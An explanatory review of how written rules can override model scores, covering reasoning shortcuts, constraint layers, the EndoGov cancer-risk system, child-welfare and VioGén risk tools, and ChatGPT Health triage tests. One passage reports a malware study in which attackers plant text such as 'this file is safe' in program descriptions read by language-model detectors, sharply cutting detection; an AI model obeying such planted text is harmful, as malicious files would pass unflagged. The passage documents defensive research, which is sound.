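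Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It causes harm when something else uses the concepts. If an ambulance is allowed to pass a red light when the road is clear, its software will check the concept "clear", which now means that the light is green, so the ambulance could drive into a pedestrian on a green light.

*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) defines a shortcut as a model that fits the training labels as well as any model can, but whose concept probabilities differ from the true ones. Because the fit can't improve, more training doesn't push the model toward the true probabilities. In the paper's example, a network trained on pairs of handwritten digits labeled only with their sum reads every pair that adds up to 10 as an 8 and a 2. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) points out that such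 models can be almost perfectly accurate on the final labels, so tests on those labels can't reveal the problem. An SPL can't prevent shortcuts either, because the model breaks no rule.

Treating concepts as independent makes the problem worse. If two digits add up to 3 and the only evidence is that one is a 1 and the other a 2, the network should give each order a probability of one half. With independent probabilities, it would also give 25% to two 1s and 25% to two 2s, so its digits would add up to 3 only half the time. Training therefore pushes it to choose one order with full confidence. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes this as committing to one reading without evidence. The remedies it lists include training several models to disagree and replacing the independent probabilities with a joint distribution over concepts.

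### When do the rules settle the concepts?

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the network's task as matching each kind of image to a concept. A shortcut exists if more than one matching satisfies all the rules. Suppose images A, B, C and D show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the only rules are A + D = 3 and B + C = 3. Eight matchings satisfy these rules, even if each digit may appear only once. Revealing that A is 0 means D must be 3, which leaves two matchings. Revealing B as well leaves only the correct one.

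Takemura and colleagues prove that shortcuts are absent only if swapping two concepts in a valid matching always breaks a rule. If only one matching is valid, any swap produces a different matching, which must be invalid.

The condition isn't sufficient. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules require each digit to be one more than the digit before it, with 0 following 2. The matchings (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) all satisfy the rules, although swapping any two digits in any of them breaks a rule. Deciding whether a set of rules allows shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no method can be fast on every set of rules unless P = NP.

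A search for wrong matchings took about half a second or less on each of eight benchmarks, though it stopped after finding 10,000. All eight benchmarks allowed shortcuts. Requiring the network to use each concept exactly once removed the shortcuts in two of them. One of these two used the sums 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. Without that requirement, a network could read the digits 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right.

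Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 also removes these shortcuts, because it determines the value of the 2 and therefore the values of the 3 and the 4. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests whether trained networks learn the right concepts when researchers add rules in this way.

The rules constrained the concepts far less in the driving benchmark BDD-OIA, whose concepts include red lights and pedestrians. The search reached its limit of 10,000 wrong matchings, and the repair procedure required fixing all 21 concepts by hand. Takemura and colleagues used only a few made-up cases for this benchmark, so the full training data might leave fewer shortcuts.

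The paper reports that the repair still failed after 100 steps on a second driving benchmark, which also has 21 concepts. This is hard to reconcile with the procedure it describes, in which each step fixes a concept that was not fixed before. The repair should therefore finish in at most 21 steps.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, looked for the shortcuts that trained networks actually take. In ten training runs on arithmetic tasks with handwritten digits, all 94 misreadings that left the answer correct occurred when a product was zero. Since 0 × 7 and 0 × 3 are equal, the other digit cannot be inferred from the answer. When Xu changed the rule to give 7 the role of zero, the misreadings occurred with 7 instead. About two thirds of the misreadings would be expected from ordinary, independent reading errors, so the training itself accounts for only the rest.

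Xu also found a flaw in part of the April analysis by Takemura and colleagues. That part describes groups of related shortcuts by relabeling all the concepts in the same way, which makes no sense when some concepts are colours and others are shapes. Padding every list of values to the same length lets the method run, but on one benchmark the method then fails to explain 91% of the pairs of valid matchings. It explains all of them if each concept has its own relabeling.

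### Layers that enforce numerical limits

Some rules concern quantities rather than labels. Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *CAffNet*, enforce any set of limits of the form

A(x) y ≤ b(x)

where y is the list of numbers that the network outputs, and the limits may depend on the input x. The rule that survival can't rise over time has this form. So does a floor rule.

If the network's proposal satisfies every limit, the layer outputs it unchanged. Otherwise, the layer tries subsets of the limits. For each subset, it moves the proposal to a point where those limits hold exactly, and discards that point if another limit is broken. It then outputs the nearest remaining point. Suppose a model gives a patient a 0.775 chance of surviving six months and a 0.785 chance of surviving nine. The simplest correction moves both to 0.78. The layer can also learn to move the corrected point along the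 line where the two values are equal, such as to 0.75 and 0.75, if that fits the training data better.

Zhao and colleagues prove that the output always satisfies the limits as long as some output can. Their theorem also assumes that the limits change smoothly with the input, but a floor rule that switches on at 34 °C changes them abruptly. Compliance doesn't depend on this assumption, however, because the layer outputs only points that it has checked.

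In one test, networks had to choose five numbers that minimise a function while satisfying five upper limits and three equations. A network trained with penalties broke the equations every time, but its average error was only 0.016, and an ordinary network will almost never hit an exact value. CAffNet broke none of the limits and came much closer to the minimum. It needed about 1.3 seconds for 1,000 test problems, compared with about 1 millisecond for the penalised network and 26 seconds for a conventional solver. The number of subsets it tries can double with each added limit, although a reduced version of the layer tries fewer and nearly halved the time.

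In another test, a simulated robot had to reach a target without hitting three obstacles. The penalised network broke 2.6% of the limits, and CAffNet broke none. But CAffNet's average score was about twice as high on a measure that combines distance from the target with control effort, where lower is better. Training with the layer in place was important, because when the team added the correction only after training, the robot got stuck near an obstacle. Zhao and colleagues warn that the guarantee covers only the limits that someone has specified, so the robot could still hit an obstacle missing from the list.

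### Turning written rules into logic

Giunchiglia and colleagues wrote their 243 rules by hand. Bortolotti and colleagues tested whether language models can write such rules. They gave 11 models with downloadable weights a plain-English description of each task and a list of the labels with their meanings. The models had to write the rule as a logical formula, and could correct syntax errors after seeing the error message.

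The researchers then compared the combinations each formula allowed with those the correct formula allowed. The best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, had an average F1 of 0.786 over 18 tasks and several ways of asking, and 7.8% of its formulas had syntax errors. The worst model had an average F1 of 0.04, and 56% of its formulas had syntax errors. Detailed descriptions raised the average F1 across models from 0.33 to 0.46. Asking for Python code instead of a formula in words also helped. The best of these models dates from 2025, so newer ones may do better.

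A wrong formula can be too permissive, too strict or both. Someone who reads "may go forward if" as "may go forward only if" would write forward ⇒ (green ∧ clear). This formula allows the one combination the original rule forbids, and forbids three that it allows. In an SPL, a formula that is too strict makes some correct answers impossible, whatever the input. With a semantic loss, the same mistake only biases training, and good labels can partly correct it. Most of the errors in the study made the formula too permissive.

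To see how much such errors matter, Bortolotti and colleagues put formulas from three of the models into SPLs, using the best way of prompting for them. All 18 formulas from gpt-oss-120b were usable, and 16 were exactly right. One of the two smaller models failed to produce a usable formula for six of the tasks, and the other failed for seven. One of the smallest model's usable formulas excluded 98% of the valid answers, and the network's F1 fell from 0.81 to 0.70.

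On average, the networks with usable formulas did almost as well as those with hand-written ones. On two image-recognition tasks, F1 fell by 0.06 to 0.09 even though all three models wrote formulas that were logically identical to the expert's. Those drops must come from the training or from how the program compiled the formulas, so a small drop in F1 is a poor test of whether a formula is right. Directly comparing the combinations that the formulas allow is more reliable, but it requires a correct formula, which a user without an expert doesn't have.

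## When should a written rule override the score?

A rule layer runs outside the model. It checks written conditions against the case record and can raise the score whatever kind of model produced it, so a hospital can add one to a product that it can't open or retrain. If f(x) is the model's score, and rule k has a minimum score mₖ, then

final score = the largest of f(x) and the mₖ of every rule whose condition holds

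For example, the floor rule for hypothermia raises a score from 0.05 to 0.22, so the system flags the patient, but the rule leaves a score of 0.60 unchanged.

A written rule should override the score if a program can reliably tell when the rule's condition holds and enough of the cases the rule newly flags turn out to be positive.

### Counting what a rule flags

Suppose a rule marks 200 of 100,000 cases as positive, and the model scores all 200 at 0.05, below the threshold of 0.22. If 90% of the 200 are truly positive, the rule catches 180 cases that the model missed and adds 20 false alarms. If only 30% are, it catches 60 and adds 140 false alarms.

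The 30% rule can still be worth having. If the staff chose a threshold of 0.22 because they consider a flag worthwhile at any risk above 22%, they accept up to 0.78/0.22 = 3.5 false alarms for each case caught, and the 30% rule produces 2.3. With a threshold of 0.5, they would accept only one false alarm per case caught, so the 30% rule would do more harm than good, but the 90% rule would still be worth having.

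The threshold applies to the share of positives among the cases that the rule newly flags. Suppose a rule flags 200 cases, of which 60 (30%) are positive, and the model already flags 50 of the 200, including 45 of the positives. The rule then adds 150 flags but catches only 15 more positives. That 10% rate is too low for a threshold of 0.22.

If 60 of 200 cases are positive, the true rate probably lies between 24% and 37%, but if only three of ten are, it could be anywhere from 7% to 65%. Decisive features are often rare, so there may be too few cases to estimate the rate well, and the argument for the rule then depends on knowledge of the field. The count can also mislead once the rule is in use. If nurses warm the hypothermic patients and more of them survive, the rule's positive rate falls because the rule is working. Records from before the rule was introduced give a less biased estimate.

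The choice of minimum score affects calibration. A cautious developer might set it at 0.9 so that nobody ignores the alarm. Suppose the rule raises 200 cases to 0.9, and the model itself gives 0.9 to 300 others, of which 270 are positive. If 90% of the rule's cases are positive, then 450 of the 500 cases at 0.9 are positive and the score remains calibrated. If only 30% of the rule's cases are positive, the total falls to 330 of 500, or 66%, and the score becomes misleading even for the 300 cases that the model scored correctly.

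A minimum of 0.3 raises the same alarm without this distortion. For the 30% rule, the mean squared error over the 200 cases is 0.27 with the model alone, 0.57 with a minimum of 0.9, and 0.21 with a minimum of 0.3. Another solution is to leave the score unchanged and show the rule's alarm separately, with the reason.

Overriding a calibrated model in some cases can also leave it miscalibrated on the rest. In an earlier example, 1,000 patients scored 0.05 and 50 died, including 15 of the 20 who were hypothermic. If a rule raises the scores of those 20, the other 980 keep a score of 0.05, which is slightly too high because only 3.6% of them died. The developer can correct this by recalibrating the model on the patients not covered by a rule.

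### Before or after the model

A rule can also settle a case before anyone looks at the score. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has one rule of this kind and another that depends on the score. Call workers decide which reports the county should investigate. To help them, a statistical tool uses county records to score each report from 1 to 20.

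Regulations require workers to investigate certain reports, including those of bodily injury or sexual abuse, whatever the score. These made up 19% of the reports in the study. The other rule uses the tool's score for predicting whether the authorities will remove a child from home. If that score is 18 or more, the screen displays "mandatory screen-in", and a worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Despite the label, workers investigated only 66% of these reports.

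A rule that runs before the model works even when there is no score, which happened for 7.5% of reports to the hotline. It also ensures that someone investigates every case it covers, which avoids the selective labels problem for those cases. A rule that runs after the model lets developers record how often the rule and the model disagree. Developers can get the advantages of both orders by applying the rule first and still running the model in the background.

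### When rules disagree

Floor rules never conflict with each other. If one requires at least 0.22 and another at least 0.5, a score of 0.5 satisfies both. Rules can conflict when some of them lower the risk score, as in endometrial cancer (cancer of the womb lining).

Doctors classify these patients as low, intermediate, high-intermediate or high risk. European guidelines give some genetic markers precedence over the tumour's appearance. A mutation in the gene POLE puts a tumour in the low-risk group even if its cells look aggressive, while an abnormal form of the protein p53 usually means high risk. *EndoGov* (Dai, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that enforces this order.

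EndoGov first extracts facts from microscope slides, genetic data and patient records, and enters them in reports with fixed fields. It then checks 12 rules, seven of which can settle a case outright:

| Priority | Condition | Risk group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | POLE mutation | Low |
| 2 | Abnormal p53 | High |
| 2 | Abnormal p53, stage IA, no growth into the muscle of the womb | High-intermediate |
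| 3 | Mismatch-repair deficiency (a fault in DNA repair), stage II or later | High-intermediate |
| 4 | Stage III or later | High |
| 4 | Serous, clear-cell or undifferentiated tumour | High |
| 4 | Stage IVB | High |

When more than one rule matches, the system applies the one with the smallest priority number and breaks ties in favor of the higher risk group. That tie-break would put the general p53 rule ahead of the stage IA exception, so the exception carries a separate mark that gives it precedence. If none of the seven rules applies, the system looks up the case in the guideline's table, and it consults a language model only if the table gives no confident answer. The language model can't change a result set by one of the seven rules.

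Even this short list has questionable overlaps. A stage III tumour with mismatch-repair deficiency meets both the mismatch-repair rule (priority 3) and the advanced-stage rule (priority 4). By the printed order, the mismatch-repair rule applies and puts the patient in the lower of the two risk groups. But in the paper's tally of which rule decided each case, the advanced-stage rule decided 54 cases and the mismatch-repair rule decided none, so the program probably doesn't follow the printed order. The printed order also puts a POLE-mutated tumour in the low-risk group at stage IVB, when it has spread to distant organs. Specialists should decide whether the guideline intends either result. Two researchers had checked the rules against the guideline, and a formal review by three cancer specialists was still planned.

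### How well EndoGov worked

Dai and colleagues tested EndoGov on 541 patients from a public cancer database. The rules settled 279 cases and left 262 for the guideline table and the language model. EndoGov put 94.3% of all patients in the correct group, compared with 90.4% for the best neural network in the study.

The violation rate covers the 224 patients for whom the system found a decisive marker. EndoGov broke the rules in two cases, or about 0.9%, while three neural networks that combined several kinds of data did so in 6.4% to 7.8%. In both of EndoGov's violations, the program wrongly applied the stage IA exception. Replacing the language model didn't help, because the mistake was in the rule code.

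Other versions of the system show what each part contributes:

| System | Accuracy | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 46.0% | 17.3% |
| GPT-4o, with rules applied to its answer | 52.9% | 0% |
| Rules and guideline table only | 80.0% | 0.9% |
| Rules, with logistic regression for the other cases | 88.4% | 0% |
| EndoGov with GPT-4o | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| EndoGov with Qwen2.5-72B | 79.1% | 0.9% |

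Dai and colleagues argue that rules should be part of the decision process, not a wrapper around a finished answer. Their design records which clause of the guideline decided each case and where the evidence came from. But the wrapper enforced the rules at least as well, with no violations. GPT-4o with a wrapper had low accuracy because it did badly on the cases that no rule settled. A hospital that mainly wants to enforce the rules could use them with logistic regression, which needs no language model.

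Rules can't help when the system fails to detect the marker. In a separate audit of 212 patients with a POLE mutation or abnormal p53, the system found the marker in 201 and missed it in 11. It still put six of those 11 in the correct group but misclassified the other five (2.4% of the 212). The audit found no errors among the patients whose marker the system had detected, but it left out 12 borderline cases, including both violations. Accuracy was 98.6% where direct test results were available and 85.2% where the system had to infer the tumour's type from gene activity.

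This weakness was more serious in 95 patients from another database. The system misidentified the genetic type of 20 tumours and put 15 of those patients in the wrong risk group. All 15 had abnormal p53 that the system had missed, so it never applied the p53 rule. Fourteen were high-risk patients whom it placed in a lower group. Dai and colleagues suggest referring uncertain cases to a doctor. If the system had released only the 17 results determined by a decisive rule, all 17 would have been correct, but doctors would have had to review the other 78.

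For the 95 patients, accuracy means agreement with the guidelines, because the researchers derived the correct answers from the same guidelines as the rules. The accuracy figures don't measure how well the system predicts what happens to patients. Survival data on 537 of the original patients, 90 of whom died, provide some independent support, since each step up in risk group roughly doubled the death rate. But that supports the guidelines' grouping at least as much as it supports the program.

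### The rule's result as one more feature

Giving the model the rule's result as an extra input doesn't guarantee that its output will follow the rule, because training determines how much that input counts. If the condition is rare, a penalty on large weights can keep the input's effect small, as it did for the ten poisoned patients, and other features can cancel what remains. Training can even give the input a weight with the wrong sign.

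This appears to have happened in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (Basciano, Farina and Monteleone, November 2026). System One models, a type released that September, read a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and return a probability for each answer without generating text. The researchers used analysis tools to describe Windows programs in words without running them. These descriptions quote text from inside the file, so an attacker can plant a sentence such as "this file is safe". A filter looks for such text and adds a warning line to the description, but leaves the planted text in place.

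One of their detectors, A2, is a small network trained on a System One model's internal representation of a file's description. Another, S1Mal, combines a similar score with the model's answers to 32 questions about behaviour, such as whether the program injects code into other programs. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless files. They then planted 14 texts in the descriptions of test files and measured how much of the malware each detector still caught.

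| Malware detected | A2 | S1Mal |
|---|---|---|
| No planted text | 88.0% | 89.5% |
| Planted text | 72.0% | 52.0% |
| Planted text and warning line | 33.0% | 28.0% |

The filter caught all 14 planted texts, but its warning made detection much worse. In the development files, the warning appeared on 16.67% of harmless programs and 2.00% of malware. Basciano and colleagues conclude that the detectors had learned to treat the warning as evidence that a file was harmless. In a naive Bayes filter, the warning would get a weight of ln(0.02/0.1667) = −2.1, enough to lower a malware score of 90% to 52%. That weight would be right for the development files but wrong once attackers start planting text. Retraining the detectors on malware with planted text would have tested this explanation directly.

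A direction rule would have stopped the warning from lowering the score, but training would then probably have given the warning almost no effect. The warning is also unsuitable for a floor rule, because only about one in 800 files with it would be malware if 1% of files are malicious and the warning is as common as it was in the development files. Basciano and colleagues recommend showing the warning to the analyst separately, outside the text the model reads.

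Dai and colleagues also tried adding a decisive feature, the tumour's genetic type, to two of the neural networks in their cancer study as four yes-or-no inputs. One network's accuracy fell from 89.3% to 67.9%, and the other's from 90.4% to 46.1%. A modified version of the first network still broke the rules in 3.3% of cases. These drops in accuracy are suspiciously large, since a network can learn to ignore four inputs. The team didn't change the training settings, which may explain much of the drop, so this is weaker evidence than the malware result.

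### Do people see too many exceptions?

Staff can override a score without any written rule, as in Meehl's example of the broken leg. In 1989 Meehl and fellow psychologists Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that people who are free to do this see too many exceptions, so their wrong corrections outnumber the right ones. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) reviews experiments in which people received a formula's answer and could try to improve on it. In the few settings studied by then, they did worse than the formula alone.

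In one experiment, people had to pick the winners of a baseball award after learning that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Both experts and novices would have done better by always following this rule. The experts did worse than the novices, apparently because they followed the rule less often, even though they were more likely to remember the actual winner. Experts given a simple rule for distinguishing neurosis from psychosis were also less accurate than the rule.

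Dawes tested the same idea on graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The psychology department planned to reject applicants automatically if their grades and test scores were too low. Before the change took effect, Dawes told the rest of the admissions committee that they would see only applicants above the cut-off, but he secretly included some below it who had special strengths. The committee rated none of them high enough for a chance of admission, because other applicants had similar strengths and better scores.

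These tasks had no equivalent of a body temperature of 33 °C. The results show that people overrate moderately informative details, but are weaker evidence of how people treat decisive ones. Dawes and colleagues also acknowledge some exceptions in medicine, including a study in which a specialist who had examined intensive-care patients predicted outcomes better than APACHE-II, a standard scoring system. They point out that the next version, APACHE-III, did better than such judgements, and they argue that a formula could include whatever the specialist had noticed. A rule layer does this for a decisive feature by putting the exception in writing.

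### Staff who caught wrong scores

A software fault at the Allegheny hotline provided evidence from real work. After the scoring tool was introduced in August 2016, some of its inputs were wrong, often because a database query returned zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated the scores and compared them with those that workers had seen. Their data cover 11,802 reports and exclude those the law required the county to investigate.

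Workers often made the right decision when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the rest. The results supported these choices, since the county opened a case for more than half of the underrated families it investigated in this range, but for only 15% of the other families it investigated. Among reports that should have carried the "mandatory" label, workers investigated nearly the same share whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

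Workers were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 57% of the reports mistakenly labeled "mandatory", not far below the 66% for all reports with that label. The share of high-scoring reports that they investigated rose after the tool was introduced, so they had not simply ignored it.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that workers did well because they could hear the call, look up the original records and draw on experience from before the tool existed. New staff who have always worked with a score might do worse. The tool's mistakes were also easier to catch than ordinary categorical errors, because the tool had used wrong inputs and the workers had the right ones. The hospital models, by contrast, gave low scores to patients whose dangerous readings were in the data.

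### Deference to low scores in Spain

VioGén, a system run by Spain's Interior Ministry, is the usual example of staff trusting a score too much. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, a police officer fills in a questionnaire. A formula turns the answers into a risk level, which determines how the police protect her. Officers can raise the level by hand, but AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study in which they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, an outside audit, gives the same figure and concludes that in practice an algorithm makes the decision.

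If 95% of the results were right, officers who checked every result carefully would agree with about 95% of them, so that rate of agreement doesn't prove that officers accept results without checking. The hotline study is more informative because it isolates the cases in which the score was wrong.

The closest equivalent for VioGén is a count of deaths. According to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, a judicial review covered 98 women who were killed after a VioGén assessment, 55 of whom the system had rated at negligible or low risk. Those 55 women were not protected enough, whether or not an officer could have known. But the review covered only women who had died, so it can't show how many others officers protected by raising the risk level. If most women receive one of the lower ratings, many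 of the deaths will be among them even when the ratings are sound. About 8% of women rated at negligible risk and 14% of those rated at low risk reported further harm, so the two levels differed in the expected direction.

The AI Incident Database's account of the Eticas audit gives more direct evidence of deference. Officers raised the risk level less often when they felt overworked, and Eticas warned about the lack of clear instructions on when to intervene. However, the audit's sample of victims and lawyers was not representative. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) adds that Eticas had limited data, and that the more favourable evaluations were by researchers who work on the tool with the government.

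Most of this evidence concerns earlier versions. VioGén 2 came into use in October 2024, and *The new protocol adapts the operating procedure* (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025) gives 1 July 2025 as the start date for the new police protocol. An official quoted by the Ministry of Territorial Policy (2025) says new questions and better calibration lower the risk of error. The system now has four risk levels, from low to extreme, and no longer uses "negligible" (Spain's Interior Ministry, *Datos Estadísticos Sistema VioGén a 31 10 2025*, 2025). Madrid's regional government has asked for a review of the questionnaires because police had rated three of the last four women killed in the region since October 2025 as low risk, though four deaths are too few to judge the new version.

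A written rule would be hard to design here because no known feature reliably identifies these cases. In *Intimate partner homicide risk assessment by police in Spain*, López-Ossorio, González-Álvarez and colleagues (2020) developed a separate homicide scale for an earlier version. It identified 84% of the homicide cases in their study and wrongly flagged 40% of the others. Of the flagged cases, 19% were homicides, which implies that homicides made up about a tenth of the cases studied. If one in 1,000 women assessed were killed, about 0.2% of the scale's flags would be correct. A floor rule based on the scale would put at least 40% of the women assessed at the highest level, far more than the police could protect intensively.

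### The case against written rules

Rules go out of date because the knowledge behind them changes. Spain's Interior Ministry's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), which introduced the new VioGén protocol, lists earlier versions from 2007, 2008, 2016 and 2019. Dai and colleagues estimate that updating EndoGov for each change to the cancer guidelines would take three to five person-days, including testing and medical approval. That is a small effort compared with the harm of a wrong treatment, but somebody has to notice the change and be responsible for updating the rules. Otherwise, the program keeps applying the outdated rule exactly as written, with no sign of trouble.

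Rules also become harder to check as they accumulate, because any two could conflict. Twelve rules form 66 pairs, and the 243 rules for road scenes form 29,403. Most pairs never apply to the same case, but someone has to confirm that again whenever a rule changes. The new Spanish protocol makes these checks easier by merging several instructions into one document.

The hardest objection to answer is that a rule covers only what its author foresaw. A hospital with a perfect rule for hypothermia may still miss a poisoned patient, and a program that checks for abnormal p53 does nothing if the test result is missing. The hospital therefore needs the model for cases that no rule covers. It also needs rules for missing data as well as for dangerous values, such as one that could send a case to a doctor when the p53 result is missing.

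The damage from a bad rule depends on whether it raises or lowers the score. A floor rule that fires by mistake causes a false alarm, which a nurse or analyst can dismiss. A rule that lowers the score can hide a real danger, and staff may not look at the case again. If EndoGov wrongly detects a POLE mutation in an aggressive tumour, its highest-priority rule puts the patient in the low-risk group and overrides every other sign. Such a rule should require a direct test of the marker, and a doctor should confirm the result before anyone withholds treatment.

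## Do language models that know the rules still break them?

The hospital mortality models learned only from numbers, not from text about slow breathing. A large language model learns from text that includes medical guidelines, so it can usually state the rule when asked, and in that sense it knows the rule. But stating a rule and judging a case are separate outputs, and nothing in the model's design forces them to agree. Researchers can test whether they do by giving the model cases that a rule settles.

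### The emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which gives health advice to the public, on 7 January 2026. From 9 to 11 January, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested whether it recommends the right level of care (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added measurements such as blood tests. Each of these 60 versions had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and gender, added an obstacle to getting care, or added a remark such as a friend playing down the symptoms. This produced 960 responses.

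The prompt required a short explanation followed by one of four letters, which stood for staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or going to the emergency room now. Three doctors had used published guidelines to set the correct level of urgency for each vignette. For half of the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

Only four vignettes had the emergency room as the sole correct answer. They covered two conditions, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a buildup of acids in the blood. ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level of care in 33 of the 64 responses (52%), 28 of them about asthma. After a referee questioned the small number of emergencies, the team added stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the aorta, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right. Its error rate across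 all six conditions was 17%, so the 52% rate for the first two doesn't apply to emergencies in general.

The evidence is also weaker than the number of responses suggests. As the referee pointed out in the published peer review of Ramaswamy and colleagues, most of the 16 variations hardly changed the answers, so the 64 responses carry little more information than repeated answers to the same four vignettes.

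Some press reports made the results sound worse. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) reported that the tool sent "a suffocating woman" to a later appointment in 84% of attempts. The asthma patient in the study could speak in full sentences, and the 84% closely matches the share of missed emergencies that were asthma, which is a different measure. The article also reported that the tool told 64.8% of people with minor problems to seek immediate care, but the study's figure covers any advice more urgent than staying at home, including seeing a doctor within weeks.

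### Explanations that named the danger

The asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times in 12 hours with only partial relief. In the version with measurements, blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. In one response, the model called this "an early sign you're not ventilating as well", then noted that the patient was still speaking in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The model wrote its explanation before its answer letter, so it had already written down the warning sign when it chose.

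In the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency room all 16 times when it had no blood tests. When it was given blood tests that pointed to ketoacidosis, it advised waiting in five of 16 responses. Four of those five explanations mention ketoacidosis by name, but they also cite reassuring details, such as normal potassium and the patient's ability to sip fluids. This resembles the additive models, in which harmless features cancel a dangerous one. ChatGPT Health may not have reached its answers that way, though, because a language model's explanation need not describe the calculation that produced its answer.

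The stated confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, so it was not a useful warning sign of errors. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found no significant link between confidence and accuracy among responses to the same vignette.

ChatGPT Health is also meant to show a crisis-line banner to users at high risk of suicide. In one scenario, where a user described suicidal thoughts and a method, the banner appeared in all 16 runs without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with them. One of the researchers calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk" in *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the team's institution. The counts suggest that the alerts are unreliable more than inverted. The banner appeared in 16 of 96 runs when the user had active thoughts and a method, 23 of 96 when the study classed the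 thoughts as active but without a method, and 2 of 32 when the thoughts were passive.

### OpenAI's reply and a retest

OpenAI told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for giving a verdict on a single message. It told Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, that it welcomes independent research and keeps updating the model, but that the study does not reflect typical use. A referee had similarly objected to forcing the model to answer with a letter. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that fixed answers make the results reproducible. They also argued that real users' incomplete messages would be unlikely to produce better advice than the study's tidy ones.

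Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure in consumer health AI*, tested how much the format matters. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they tested general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In their first experiment, with their own version of the asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency room in 4 of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter and in all 25 when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose it when it had to answer with a letter and always did when it could answer freely. Two Claude models chose the emergency room every time in both formats.

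An earlier version of the paper concluded from such results that the format, rather than the models' ability, caused the failures. The team then ran the original 60 vignettes through six models, got the opposite result on average, and has since narrowed its claim. The table shows the share of answers within the doctors' accepted range and, for the four emergency vignettes, the share of answers that were not urgent enough.

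| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Not urgent enough, four emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |

With the original prompt, the models missed the emergency only in the asthma vignette without measurements. When they had the measurements, they chose the emergency room in all 12 runs, while ChatGPT Health chose it in 3 of 16. The original study's log lists a version of gpt-5-mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health, so a smaller model may explain part of the difference. The comparison is loose because the retest used only one of the 16 variants.

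The 50% for free text is harder to interpret. Two language models converted each answer into a letter, and every answer they scored as not urgent enough got the letter for "within 24 to 48 hours". Yet many of these answers told the patient to be seen that day and to go to the emergency room under stated conditions, such as a high glucose reading. A doctor reviewed two of them and rated both safe. Of all the free-text answers, 60% made the advice depend on something the patient had not yet checked or reported.

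That gives OpenAI's objection some support, since a single-message test ends before the patient can reply. But it does not show that the full conversation would go well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test with scripted patient replies, and call it the most important experiment missing from this research.

The doctor also disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency room. If doctors dispute the rule, the 28 asthma responses are weak evidence of categorical errors. Only four responses named ketoacidosis and still advised waiting, but they are stronger evidence.

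### Information that does not reach the answer

In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models on the same 60 vignettes to find where the answer format has its effect. They trained a simple classifier to recognise emergencies from a model's activity while the model processed the case description. The classifier's AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00 whether the model would later answer with a letter or in free text, so the model's activity clearly encoded the urgency of the case in both formats.

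When the model chose a letter, the features that the team had linked to medical content were inactive, and most of the measured activity related to the list of options. This is consistent with the idea that a model can represent the danger and still fail to use that information. It does not prove the idea, because the team followed only three medical features per layer, and the model may carry the same information in other forms.

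Answering in free text instead of letters raised accuracy by 17 percentage points for the smallest model, Gemma 3 4B, but lowered it by 10 points for the 12B version. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues also cite Basu and colleagues, who found a "knowledge–action gap" of 53 percentage points in another small model, Qwen 2.5 7B. Four attempts to correct the gap by changing the model's internal activity did not work reliably.

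### What an average hides

ChatGPT Health gave an acceptable answer in 81% of all 960 responses, but in only 12.5% of those about the asthma emergency. As with the hypothermic patients in the invented hospital, you can't tell from the average that one kind of case fails almost every time.

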